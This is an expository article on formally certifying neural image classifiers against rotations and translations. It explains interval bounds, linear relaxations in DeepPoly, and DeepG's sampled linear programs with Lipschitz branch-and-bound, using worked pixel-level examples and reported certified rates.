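# Certifying image classifiers against rotation and translation: interval bounds, linear programs and transformations encoded as network layers

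## Rotated images, interpolation and what has to be proved

Geometric robustness certification is a branch of neural network verification. It aims to prove mathematically that no rotation or translation within a stated range changes a particular trained classifier's answer for a particular image. The classifier is a neural network that computes a score for each class, such as each of the ten digits, from the image's pixel values. Its answer is the class with the highest score.

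People want such proofs because a network that does very well on upright, centred images can fail when the same images are moved slightly. In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) trained an ordinary network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and it classified 98.7% of them correctly. They then tried 100 random shifts of each digit, by up to two pixels in each direction, and changed the network's answer for 52% of the digits. For a network trained on randomly shifted digits, the figure was only 4%. But testing 100 shifts proves nothing about the infinitely many others. For 46.5% of the digits, Balunović and colleagues proved that no shift in this range would change the second network's answer. About half the digits were therefore neither proved safe nor successfully attacked.

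In some applications, leaving the question open is not acceptable. In *Certified geometric robustness* (2026), Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA have runway detection during landing in mind.

A little notation makes the task exact. Let x be the image, c its correct class, and κ the parameters of the transformation: one angle for a rotation, two distances for a translation. Let g(κ) be the transformed image and fᵢ the network's score for class i. The parameter range is the set of all κ that the proof has to cover, for example every angle from −30 to 30 degrees. The claim to prove is

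f_c(g(κ)) > fᵢ(g(κ)) for every other class i and every κ in the parameter range.

The image and the network are fixed, and only κ varies. Because κ varies continuously, trying values one at a time cannot verify the claim.

### The value of one pixel

The obvious way to rotate an image would be to take each pixel and move it. But the moved pixels land between grid positions and leave holes, so software works backwards. For each pixel of the output it asks which point of the original image would end up there. That point is the pixel's preimage. With coordinates measured from the centre of the image, a rotation by the angle θ gives the output pixel (x, y) the preimage

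(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ),

and a translation by v₁ and v₂ gives it the preimage

(x − v₁, y − v₂).

The preimage usually falls between pixels, where the original image has no value. Bilinear interpolation supplies one, as a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Suppose the pixels sit one unit apart and the preimage lies in the grid cell whose lower-left pixel is (i, j), a fraction a of the way across and a fraction b of the way up. With p for the original pixel values, the interpolated value is

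ξ = (1−a)(1−b)·p(i, j) + a(1−b)·p(i+1, j) + (1−a)b·p(i, j+1) + ab·p(i+1, j+1).

The four weights always add up to one. Near the border, some of the four pixels may not exist, and *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) sets those to 0. A last step can change contrast and brightness, turning ξ into αξ + β, where α is the contrast and β the brightness. Each output pixel has its own pixel-value function, which covers the whole calculation from the parameters to that pixel's final value.

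Balunović and colleagues give an example in which they rotate a digit by −45 degrees. They number the pixels by odd integers, so neighbours are two units apart. The output pixel (5, 1) has its preimage at (2√2, 3√2), or about (2.83, 4.24). This point lies in the cell between 1 and 3 horizontally and between 3 and 5 vertically, 91% of the way across and 62% of the way up. The pixel (3, 5) therefore gets a weight of 0.57, (3, 3) gets 0.35, and the two on the left together get the remaining 0.09 or so. The interpolated grey value is about 0.30, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

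A certificate holds only for the interpolation rule it assumes. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof of robustness to interpolated rotations. Its rule weights nearby pixels by their distance from the preimage and ignores any that are more than one unit away, whereas most later work uses the standard bilinear formula. Rotating an image by the same angle produces slightly different results under the two rules.

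### Continuous, with kinks

The pixel (5, 1) also shows how the pixel-value function behaves over a range of angles. As the angle goes from 0 to −45 degrees, the preimage moves along a circle around the centre. It starts in the cell [3, 5] × [1, 3], crosses into [3, 5] × [3, 5] at about −24.7 degrees, and enters [1, 3] × [3, 5] at about −42.7 degrees. (Fischer and colleagues use the range around the first crossing as their example, but give it as 23 to 26 degrees because they measure angles in the opposite direction.) Each cell is an interpolation region, within which the same four pixels enter the formula. Crossing an edge into the next cell replaces two of them.

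The value does not jump when the preimage crosses from one region to another, because only the two pixels at the ends of the shared edge have any weight there, and both regions use them. The slope, however, can change abruptly. For example, as the preimage slides along a row of three pixels with values 0, 1 and 0.2, the value climbs to 1 at a rate of 1 per pixel and then falls at a rate of 0.8 per pixel. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) state in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* that the interpolation is continuous everywhere but can fail to be smooth on the boundaries of the regions. Methods that rely on derivatives therefore have to treat each region separately.

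Inside a region the function still bends. Multiplying out the bilinear formula gives a constant, a term in a, a term in b, and the product term

ab·[p(i, j) − p(i+1, j) − p(i, j+1) + p(i+1, j+1)].

A horizontal shift changes only a, so the value changes linearly until the preimage leaves the region. A translation in both directions changes both a and b, and their product makes the function quadratic. For example, a two-by-two chequerboard might have white pixels (1) at the lower left and upper right and black pixels (0) at the other two corners. The value falls from 1 to 0.5 and rises back to 1 along the diagonal between the white pixels, and it rises from 0 to 0.5 and falls back to 0 along the other diagonal. This surface is a saddle, neither convex nor concave, so the easy kinds of optimisation don't apply. With rotation, a and b depend on the sine and cosine of the angle, so the curve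 bends even where the product term vanishes.

### A ball of pixel changes fits badly

Most work on verifying neural networks has dealt with a simpler disturbance, in which each pixel may change independently by up to some small amount ε. The possible images form a box around the original, which is a ball in the maximum norm. Reusing the same verification tools for rotation, by choosing ε large enough for the ball to contain all the rotated images, has two problems.

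The more obvious problem is the radius. If a stroke has a sharp edge, a shift of half a pixel changes the pixels along that edge by 0.5. But a ball of radius 0.5 around any image with values between 0 and 1 contains the uniform grey image with every pixel at 0.5. The balls around every 3 and every 8 therefore share this image. No classifier can label it both 3 and 8, so none could pass the test on both digits, however well it handles half-pixel shifts. For comparison, Singh and colleagues tested one small MNIST network on radii from 0.005 to 0.03.

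The ball's other problem is that it lets pixels vary independently. Take a thin stroke, a row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, and shift it to the right by t, where t runs from 0 to 1. The middle pixel then has the value 1 − t and the right-hand pixel the value t, so their sum is always 1. A set that lets both vary freely between 0 and 1 also contains the pair (0, 0), where the stroke has vanished, and the pair (1, 1), where it has doubled in width, though no shift produces either. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the ball has 784 dimensions, while the images produced by varying a single angle form a curve within it. The earliest certifiers gave each pixel its own interval, which helps with the radius but still lets the pixels vary independently.

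### Where plain enumeration works

Certification needs no enclosing set under nearest-neighbour interpolation, because a continuous range of angles yields only finitely many different images. Each output pixel copies the closest original pixel, so rotating a digit of 28 by 28 pixels by 1.0000 degrees and by 1.0001 degrees usually gives the same image. Larger images change with smaller differences in angle, but the number of different results is finite for an image of any size.

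Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, built a tool called VeriVis on this observation. As the image rotates, each pixel position moves along a circle around the centre, and its rounded position changes only where the circle crosses a line halfway between two rows or two columns. VeriVis computes the angles of these crossings for every pixel and sorts them. The image stays the same between two neighbouring angles on the list, so one test covers all the angles between them. For an image of n pixels, the list has at most on the order of n² entries. Rotations of up to 2 degrees either way give at most 95,496 angles for an image of 224 by 224 pixels and 225,552 for one of 299 by 299. Translation by up to ten pixels needs only 400 tests.

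These numbers are large, but checking every case is still feasible. On a laptop with a graphics card, Pei and colleagues needed about 715 seconds per image to check the rotations for VGG-19, a large classifier of everyday photographs, and under 9 seconds for the translations. VGG-19 did poorly, with about 25,000 of the rotations changing its answer, averaged over ten images. Enumeration itself has several advantages. It requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings, works on networks of any size that one can run, and always gives a definite answer.

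With bilinear interpolation, the four weights change with every change of the angle, however small, and the grey values change with them. Balunović and colleagues point out that the set of transformed images is then uncountable, so it cannot be enumerated. Rounding the results to 256 grey levels would in principle make the set finite again, though much larger than under nearest-neighbour copying, but the certifiers treat pixel values as real numbers. A VeriVis proof does not cover a system that interpolates bilinearly, because the blended images are not among those it enumerates.

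### Enclose the images, then check the network

The methods for bilinear interpolation work in two stages. The first computes a set C that is guaranteed to contain every transformed image and has a shape simple enough to calculate with, such as a box or a region with flat sides. In the second, a network verifier tries to prove that the network assigns the correct class to every image in C. If it succeeds, the network also classifies every transformed image correctly, because C contains them all.

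However, C also contains images that no rotation can produce. If the network misclassifies one of them, the proof fails even if the original claim is true. The proof can also fail because a calculation inside the verifier is too loose. Batten and colleagues describe the outcome in terms of the margin, the score of the correct class minus that of a rival. A verifier typically computes a lower bound on the margin over all of C. If the bound is positive for every rival, the image is certified, but if it is negative for any rival, the question remains undecided.

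A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false claim. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample in the input set it received. Here that set is C, so a complete verifier may return a genuine counterexample in C that corresponds to no angle, and only a tighter C would remove it. Any method that proves such claims with certainty must be sound, while completeness is desirable but not required. Fischer and colleagues wrote in 2020 that complete methods do not scale and incomplete ones lose too much precision. Soundness also requires accounting for rounding errors in computer arithmetic. Singh and colleagues designed their verifier, DeepPoly, to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and they note that some earlier tools were sound only for exact arithmetic.

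Splitting the parameter range into smaller pieces makes the enclosure C tighter. For example, the range from −10 to 10 degrees can be split into ten pieces of 2 degrees each. Each piece needs its own enclosure and its own run of the verifier.

What happens inside the verifier matters for the choice of C. Much of a network consists of weighted sums, and these are easy to follow exactly. Between them sit simple nonlinear functions, most often the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones by zero: y = max(0, z). If the verifier knows that z never changes sign, the ReLU is a straight line and causes no loss. Otherwise DeepPoly encloses it between two straight lines. Suppose z lies between −2 and 2. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (−2, 0) and (2, 2), and the lower line is flat, so that

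0 ≤ y ≤ 0.5z + 1.

The ReLU is convex, so its graph never rises above the line joining its ends, and the bound is sound. The bound is loose in the middle, however. At z = 0 the true output is 0, but the bound allows values up to 1. When the positive part of the interval is longer, DeepPoly uses y ≥ z as the lower line instead, because that encloses a smaller area. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) describes CROWN, a verifier that also gives each neuron its own pair of lines and handles other nonlinear functions, such as the sigmoid, in the same framework.

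Linear bounds on a ReLU's output are less simple than constant ones, but they can give tighter results later in the network because they preserve how different outputs depend on the same inputs. Singh and colleagues give an example with two inputs x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One ReLU receives x₁ + x₂ and another receives x₁ − x₂, both of which range from −2 to 2, and the next neuron adds the two outputs. Constant bounds of 0 and 2 on each output allow a sum as large as 4. With linear bounds, the sum is at most 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1. Here x₂ cancels, which leaves x₁ + 2, or at most 3. The true maximum is 2. A verifier can carry this cancellation back to the rotation angle if the bounds on the pixels are themselves linear in the angle, but it has to stop at the pixels if those bounds are constants.

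DeepPoly uses the same trick to compare the final scores. In the full version of that small network, one score lies between 1 and 5.5 and its rival between 0 and 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove which score is larger. When DeepPoly bounds the difference between the scores directly, it finds a difference of at least 1, which proves that the first score is always larger.

### What a certified rate is a share of

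Papers in this field report a certified rate, the share of test images for which the proof succeeds, but they use different denominators. Balunović and colleagues draw 100 test images, discard those that the network misclassifies without any transformation, and compute the rate over the rest. Cohen and colleagues divide by all the test images, so a misclassified image counts as a failure and the rate cannot exceed the network's accuracy.

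For accurate networks the difference is small. On MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees, Cohen and colleagues certify 86 of 100 images in one configuration. The network classifies 98 of the 100 correctly, so dividing by that number instead would give 87.8%. The difference is large on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs that is much harder to classify. For rotations of up to 10 degrees, Balunović and colleagues report 87.8% with their system DeepG, while Cohen and colleagues report 65% from their own run of DeepG. The two results are consistent, because the network in the later test classified 74% of the images correctly, and 65 divided by 74 is 87.8%.

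The convention can also make a weak network look better than it is. Balunović and colleagues report a certified rate of 82.2% for one large CIFAR-10 network under rotations of up to 2 degrees. That network's accuracy is 40.2%, so the proofs cover roughly a third of all images.

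## Interval bounds on each pixel

Singh and colleagues produced the first certificate for interpolated rotation by giving each pixel of the rotated image an interval with constant limits that hold at every angle in the range. Together, the 784 intervals of an MNIST digit form a box, which DeepPoly can take as input just as it does a ball of pixel changes. The box fits better than the ball because its sides can have different lengths. A margin pixel that stays black at every angle gets the interval [0, 0], while the interval for a pixel on the edge of a stroke may cover most of the range from 0 to 1.

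To find the intervals, Singh and colleagues run the ordinary rotation calculation with intervals in place of numbers. The rules for adding and subtracting are

[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d],

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c],

and the product of two intervals runs from the smallest to the largest of the four products of their ends. Each result contains every value that the exact calculation could give, so the final bounds are sound.

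### From a range of angles to a box of preimages

The output pixel (5, 1) from the earlier example, on the grid where neighbours are two units apart, is small enough to work by hand. Let the digit turn by −φ, with φ anywhere from 0 to 45 degrees. The preimage is then

(5 cos φ − sin φ, 5 sin φ + cos φ).

Over this range the cosine falls from 1 to 0.71 and the sine rises from 0 to 0.71. Interval arithmetic gives

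5 cos φ − sin φ: [3.54, 5] − [0, 0.71] = [2.83, 5],

5 sin φ + cos φ: [0, 3.54] + [0.71, 1] = [0.71, 4.54].

The true preimage moves along an arc from (5, 1) to (2.83, 4.24). Its horizontal coordinate covers exactly the calculated interval, [2.83, 5], because both terms, 5 cos φ and −sin φ, fall as the angle grows and so reach their extremes together. The vertical coordinate covers only [1, 4.24], which is narrower than the calculated interval, because its two terms move in opposite directions. It could reach the calculated lower bound of 0.71 only if the sine had its value at 0 degrees, which is 0, while the cosine had its value at 45 degrees, which is 0.71.

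The box overlaps six interpolation regions, two across and three up, but the arc passes through only three of them. Even the smallest box around the arc, [2.83, 5] × [1, 4.24], overlaps a fourth region, [1, 3] × [1, 3], which the arc never enters.

The box fits the arc much more closely when the range of angles is narrow. For angles from 23 to 26 degrees, Fischer and colleagues give the box [4.06, 4.21] × [2.85, 3.11] for the same pixel. They need it for the reverse task of bounding an unknown original image from its rotated copy. This box overlaps only the two regions that the arc passes through, and it is about 0.04 units taller than necessary.

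### From preimages to grey values

Each interpolation region has its own formula, so the calculation cuts the box along the grid lines and applies each region's formula to the piece inside it. This gives one interval of grey values per piece. The bound on the pixel is the smallest interval that contains all of these.

Singh and colleagues' distance-based rule gives a pixel at distance r from the preimage the weight max(0, 1 − r) and divides the weighted sum of pixel values by the total weight. For a box of preimages, the distances, the weights and their total all become intervals. Within each region, Singh and colleagues bound the grey value in two ways. The first is interval arithmetic, with the partial sums cut off at 0 and 1. The second is the range from the darkest to the brightest surrounding pixel, which must contain any weighted average of those pixels. Both bounds are sound, so the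 true value lies in their overlap.

The darkest-to-brightest bound is exact on a uniform patch, but it doesn't use the preimage's position within the cell. Interval arithmetic does, and it gives a tighter bound as the box shrinks. For example, if the preimage lies 40 to 50% of the way from a black pixel to a white one, interval arithmetic bounds the value between 0.4 and 0.5, which is exact, while the darkest-to-brightest bound gives 0 to 1.

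The original pixels can also be intervals, so a certificate can cover every rotation of every image in a small ball around the digit. Singh and colleagues use this in their experiment.

### Three sources of looseness

Interval arithmetic treats a variable that occurs twice as if it were two variables. Take a preimage a fraction d of the way between two white pixels. Its value is

(1 − d)·1 + d·1,

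which is 1 for every d. If d can be anything from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2]. The upper end would need d to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The same thing stretched the box of preimages vertically, where the angle occurred in both the sine and the cosine. In the bilinear formula each of the fractions a and b occurs four times. For two white pixels the darkest-to-brightest bound rescues the result, but it cannot do so once the surrounding pixels differ.

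A better calculation can avoid the loss in the interpolation step. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) studies images in which every pixel can move separately by a small distance, and gives the tightest possible interval for each pixel. Inside one region, the interpolated value has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the coordinates of the preimage. This is linear in each coordinate when the other is fixed, so its minimum and maximum over a rectangle occur at corners. Evaluating it at the four corners therefore gives the exact range of grey values over that piece of the box.

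Even an exact range over the box can be far too wide, because the box contains points that no angle produces. Suppose all the pixels around the arc are white except (3, 1), which is black. The arc stays at least 1.94 units from this pixel, almost a whole pixel spacing, and the value of the output pixel never drops below 0.92. But the box for 0 to 45 degrees contains the point (3, 1), where the value is 0. The tightest interval over the box is therefore [0, 1], which gives no information about the output pixel.

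Both losses appear over the shorter range from 12 to 15 degrees, where the box shrinks to [4.57, 4.68] × [2.01, 2.27] and lies inside one region. Multiplying and adding the weights as intervals gives a lower bound of 0.76 on the pixel value. Evaluating the pixel value at the box's corners instead raises the bound to 0.89. The true minimum is 0.92, and the remaining gap comes almost entirely from enclosing the arc in a box.

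The third loss, from letting the pixels vary independently, remains even if every pixel has the tightest possible interval. For the thin stroke that shifts by t, the exact interval of each of the two changing pixels is [0, 1]. Their sum is 1 in every shifted image, but the verifier has to allow a neuron that adds them any value from 0 to 2. In a fully connected network, each first-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of all 784 pixels, so it can accumulate slack from many of them. The width of its interval is the sum of the pixels' widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of that pixel's weight.

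### Splitting the range

All three losses shrink when the range of angles does. If the shift t of the thin stroke runs only from 0.5 to 0.6, the two pixels lie in [0.4, 0.5] and [0.5, 0.6], and their sum lies between 0.9 and 1.1. In the example with the black pixel, splitting the 45 degrees into fifteen 3-degree pieces raises the lower bound from 0 to 0.89, if one evaluates the corners. It also reduces the total area of the boxes from 8.3 square units to about 0.55.

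Singh and colleagues therefore split the range into sub-ranges, and the claim holds for the whole range if DeepPoly proves it on each one. They describe this as a form of trace partitioning, a program analysis technique that divides a program's possible runs into groups and analyses each group separately.

Running the verifier takes far more computation than bounding the pixels, so the method adds a second level of cutting, called batching. It cuts each sub-range into many thin slices, calculates a box of images for each slice, and then takes the smallest box that contains all of these. DeepPoly runs only once per sub-range, on this combined box. The slices nearly remove the losses from repeated variables and from enclosing the arc, because each slice covers so little of the arc. The loss from treating pixels as independent remains, because the combined box still lets every pixel vary freely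 over the whole sub-range.

Their experiment concerns one image of the digit 3 and a fully connected network with 610 hidden neurons in six layers. The claim is that the network still recognises the 3 after each pixel has changed by up to 0.001 and the image has then turned by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. They made four attempts to prove it:

| Sub-ranges | Slices in each | Time to bound the pixels | Time for DeepPoly | Proved? |
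|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

The failure with 10,000 slices is the most informative of the three. Each slice covers only 0.011 degrees, so the combined box is close to the tightest one possible. Singh and colleagues attribute the failure to the many spurious images in the box. Better arithmetic would not have helped, because the problem is the shape of the enclosure. With 220 sub-ranges of half a degree each, the pixels have much less room to vary independently. But some pixel intervals are still too wide with a single slice per sub-range, so the proof required both dividing the range into sub-ranges and cutting each sub-range into slices.

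The method uses two levels to save time. The successful attempt used 66,000 slices and spent about 2.3 milliseconds on each, while DeepPoly took about 1.5 seconds per box. Running DeepPoly on every slice would have taken more than a day instead of five and a half minutes.

Even so, the proof took eight minutes for one digit and a small network, and a single digit gives no certified rate. When Balunović and colleagues later tested the interval method on a larger set of MNIST digits and a convolutional network, it certified 7.1% of the correctly classified digits against rotations of up to 30 degrees. Splitting takes more computation when transformations have more parameters, since ten pieces in each of two directions make a hundred boxes. One response is to keep the intervals but process each one much faster. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues,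 2022) does this with a verifier for graphics processors. The other is to use an enclosure whose bounds depend on the angle.

### Linear bounds, one operation at a time

Cohen and colleagues point out that an interval is a linear bound with zero slope. Allowing other slopes lets the bounds on a pixel vary with the angle. More generally, a polyhedron, a region with flat sides defined by any number of linear inequalities, could describe all the pixels and parameters together. Balunović and colleagues considered and rejected this because the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of variables, and every pixel adds one.

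They tried DeepPoly's restricted polyhedra instead, which allow only one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each intermediate quantity. They added rules for addition and multiplication to DeepPoly's rules for networks, so that they could also propagate the bounds through the calculation that transforms the image.

This eliminates the simplest losses. For a point between two white pixels, the limits on the two terms are 1 − d and d, which add up to exactly 1 because d cancels. The two pixels of the shifting stroke also add up to exactly 1, as they should.

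The difficulty lies in multiplication. On the two-by-two chequerboard, let the preimage move along the diagonal between the white pixels, so that a and b both equal t. The value is

(1 − t)(1 − t) + t·t,

which falls from 1 to 0.5 and rises back to 1. A standard way to bound the product uv of two numbers between 0 and 1 is to use u as the upper limit and 0 as the lower one. For the two products here, the upper limits are 1 − t and t, which add up to 1. No straight line could do better. The lower limits, however, add up to 0, although the true value never falls below 0.5.

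Another valid lower limit for a product uv is u + v − 1. Applied to both products here, it gives 1 − 2t and 2t − 1, which again add up to 0. Applied to only one of them, it gives a sloping line whose average is also 0. With any of these choices, the limit for each product is on average 1/3 below the product over the range, so the two limits together are on average 2/3 below the finished function. A flat line at 0.5 is only 1/6 below the finished function on average. No rule that handles one product at a time can produce this line, because it depends on one product growing while the other shrinks.

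The full bilinear formula has four such products, and a rotation also requires computing a sine and a cosine before them. Each operation starts with bounds that are already loose and loosens them further. Balunović and colleagues consider this accumulation inherent in any method that carries bounds through the transformation step by step. Cohen and colleagues make the same criticism of later methods that approximate the sine, cosine, maximum and absolute value separately.

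Balunović and colleagues compared the restricted polyhedra with intervals and with linear bounds fitted to the whole calculation at once. The polyhedra certified 14% of the correctly classified images for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, 23% for changes of scale of up to 4%, and 12% for shearing (slanting the image) by up to 10%. Intervals certified none in any of the three tests, while the linear bounds certified 90%, 75% and 38% respectively. The comparison doesn't include rotations, which would also have needed rules for the sine and cosine.

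## Linear bounds from sampling, a linear program and Lipschitz optimisation

The best linear bounds in that comparison came from DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues built in 2019. DeepG treats the whole calculation, from the rotation angle to the grey value of one output pixel, as a single function, and fits one straight line below its graph and another above it. It does not bound the intermediate steps separately, so they do not make the final bounds looser. DeepG repeats the fitting for every pixel and every sub-range, and DeepPoly takes the lines as its input.

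### The highest line below the curve

Let G(κ) be the pixel-value function of one output pixel, and let w·κ + b be a candidate for the lower bound. With a single angle, w is just the slope of a line. With two parameters it is a pair of slopes, and the bound is a plane. The candidate is sound if

w·κ + b ≤ G(κ) for every κ in the sub-range.

Many lines meet this condition, including some that lie far below the curve. DeepG looks for the one with the smallest average gap,

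L(w, b) = average over the sub-range of [G(κ) − (w·κ + b)].

The upper bound is the mirror image of this problem. Solving both gives the pair of lines that encloses the smallest area.

The average of G is the same whichever line one picks, and the average of a linear function over an interval is its value at the midpoint. The best lower line is therefore the one that is highest at the midpoint of the sub-range while staying below the curve everywhere. This constraint is difficult to enforce because it covers infinitely many parameters on a curve with bends and kinks. DeepG first solves the problem for a limited number of parameters, then corrects the solution so that it holds for all of them.

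### Five samples and a linear program

In the first step, DeepG draws random parameters from the sub-range and computes the pixel's value at each. It then minimises the average gap between the line and the curve over these samples, requiring the line to stay below the curve only at the sampled parameters. The objective and constraints are linear in the unknowns w and b, so this is a linear program, which standard solvers can solve exactly.

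Balunović and colleagues work through the pixel (5, 1) from the earlier example, with the digit turning by −φ and φ running from 0 to 45 degrees. In radians, the range ends at about 0.785. They take five samples, and the linear program returns the line 1.07 − 0.90φ:

| Angle φ | Pixel value | Line | Gap |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
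| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |

The line passes through the first and last samples. An optimal line touches at least one sample, because a line that touched none could move up slightly and reduce every gap. Cohen and colleagues later used this fact to replace the solver with a closed formula.

The line is below the curve at all five samples, but it isn't sound. At φ = 0 the line is at 1.07, which no pixel can reach, so it is at least 0.07 too high. At 45 degrees it is at 0.36, while the pixel's value is 0.30. Both failures lie outside the range of the samples. A proof that used this line would leave out some real rotated images. More samples would tend to make such failures smaller, but no finite number could rule them out.

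### How far the line can be wrong

The second step finds a limit on the worst failure. Define

f(κ) = w·κ + b − G(κ),

which is positive wherever the line is too high. Evaluating f at many points shows only that its maximum is at least the largest value found. To get a limit from above, DeepG uses a Lipschitz constant. If f cannot change by more than L per unit of the parameter, then at a distance r from an evaluated point it can be at most L·r higher than at that point. With several parameters the sub-range is a box. If its edges have lengths h₁, h₂ and so on, and the slope limits in those directions are L₁, L₂ and so on, then everywhere in the box

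f(κ) ≤ f(centre) + ½(L₁h₁ + L₂h₂ + …).

The factor of one half appears because each point in the box is within half an edge length of the centre along every axis.

The slope limits come from automatic differentiation, which splits a calculation into elementary steps, takes the derivative of each, and combines them by the chain rule. DeepG does this with intervals in place of numbers, so the result contains the slope at every parameter in the box.

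For the pixel (5, 1), a slope limit is easy to find by hand. Its preimage has the coordinates

X = 5 cos φ − sin φ and Y = 5 sin φ + cos φ,

and their derivatives are −Y and X. Interval arithmetic has already bounded both coordinates over the 45 degrees, with X in [2.83, 5] and Y in [0.71, 4.54]. Neighbouring pixels are two units apart and their values lie between 0 and 1, so the grey value changes by at most 0.5 per unit of horizontal or vertical movement. The pixel value therefore changes by at most

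0.5 × 4.54 + 0.5 × 5 = 4.77 per radian.

The line adds 0.90, so f changes by at most 5.67 per radian. DeepG can get a smaller bound because it uses the actual pixel values and can compute bounds over narrower boxes.

Interval arithmetic overestimates here too, but a slope limit that is too large only slows the search for the maximum. It doesn't loosen the final bound, because the search continues until it has found the maximum to within a chosen tolerance.

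The kinks need a separate argument, because the derivative doesn't exist there. Batten and colleagues prove that the steepest slope among the points where the derivative does exist is a valid Lipschitz constant. The path from one parameter to another consists of smooth stretches joined without jumps, and on each stretch the value changes by at most the steepest slope times the length. So it is enough to compute an interval of slopes for each interpolation region that the preimage might enter, and take the smallest interval that contains them all. In the earlier example of a row with values 0, 1 and 0.2, the slopes are 1 and −0.8, so the combined interval is [−0.8, 1] and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

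### Branch and bound, then a shift

One limit for the whole sub-range is usually useless. In the worked example, f is about −0.2 at the midpoint. With a half-width of 0.39 and a slope limit of 5.67, the inequality allows f to reach about 2, far above the true maximum. DeepG therefore cuts the sub-range into boxes and applies a branch-and-bound search:

1. It keeps a list of boxes, each with its own limit on f, and remembers the largest value v that it has found at any centre.
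2. It takes the box with the highest limit, cuts it up, evaluates f at the new centres and calculates new limits.
3. It discards every new box whose limit is no higher than v + ε, where ε is the tolerance.
4. It stops when no box left on the list could exceed v + ε.

The true maximum then lies between v and v + ε. In the example, Balunović and colleagues set ε to 0.02 and obtain v = 0.08.

Most of the search's computation goes to boxes where the line comes close to failing. Around φ = 0.4, the line is 0.21 below the curve. For the box from 0.35 to 0.45, the limit is −0.21 + 0.05 × 5.67, or about 0.07, so the search can discard the box once it has found the 0.08 failure. Near the worst failure, boxes with the same slope limit would have to be only 0.007 radians (0.4 degrees) wide. Covering the whole range at that width would take 112 boxes.

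DeepG also uses the slope intervals for two shortcuts. If an interval doesn't contain zero, f rises or falls throughout the box in that direction, so its maximum lies on one edge and DeepG can drop the rest. For example, between φ = 0.5 and φ = 0.7 the pixel value falls by 1.75 per radian on average, faster than the line, so f rises on average. If the slope interval for a box in this range is entirely positive, f rises throughout the box and DeepG needs to check only the right-hand end. When a box has several parameters, DeepG cuts it along the edge whose length times slope limit is largest, because that edge contributes most to the uncertainty.

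The third step moves the line down by v + ε:

1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.97, which gives the sound lower bound 0.97 − 0.90φ.

This line is close to the best possible one. A sound line can be at most 1 at φ = 0 and at most 0.30 at 45 degrees, so it can be at most 0.65 at the midpoint. DeepG's line is 0.62 there, after only five samples. A constant lower bound could be at most 0.30.

The soundness of the bounds does not depend on the random sampling, because the second and third steps would make any line sound. If DeepG started from a flat line, they would produce the tightest constant bound, apart from the tolerance. Cohen and colleagues therefore considered leaving out the linear program, but found that it improves precision significantly. The released program, ETH Zurich SRI Lab's *DeepG*, also tests the finished bounds at additional sampled parameters as a sanity check. *Lipschitz Optimization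 for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) fits a line, bounds its violation and shifts it in a similar way for images taken from a moving camera.

### One parameter shared by all the pixels

Besides enclosing a smaller area, the lines for all the pixels depend on the same κ, so the verifier can no longer combine one pixel's value at one angle with another pixel's value at a different angle.

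A shift in one direction shows this most clearly. Suppose a row of the original image contains the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, and the image moves to the right by v, anywhere from 0 to 1 pixel. Each preimage stays in one interpolation region, where the value changes linearly. The second and third output pixels have the values

0.8 − 0.6v and 0.5 + 0.3v.

Each pixel's best lower and upper lines coincide with these functions, so the linear bounds are exact up to the tolerance. The tightest intervals are [0.2, 0.8] and [0.5, 0.8].

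Now let the network's margin be the sum of the two pixels minus 0.9. With the linear bounds, the margin is

(0.8 − 0.6v) + (0.5 + 0.3v) − 0.9 = 0.4 − 0.3v.

This is smallest at v = 1, where it is 0.1, so the proof succeeds. With the intervals, the smallest possible margin is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the proof fails. To reach −0.2, the image would have to shift by a whole pixel for the second output pixel and stay still for the third.

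In a real network, DeepPoly first works backwards through the layers, replacing each ReLU by its lines, until it has a lower bound on the margin of the form

c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + d,

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the pixel values. It then replaces each pixel by its lower line if the coefficient is positive and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a single linear function of κ, and its minimum lies at a corner of the sub-range. Intervals force the verifier to minimise each term separately, and the sum of separate minima can never exceed the minimum of the sum.

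When the curves bend, the verifier still allows each pixel to take any value between its two lines at a given angle, independently of the other pixels. If the lines for pixel j are a distance sⱼ apart, this can reduce the margin by up to |c₁|s₁ + |c₂|s₂ + …. The sum runs over hundreds of pixels, so the distance between the lines still matters a great deal.

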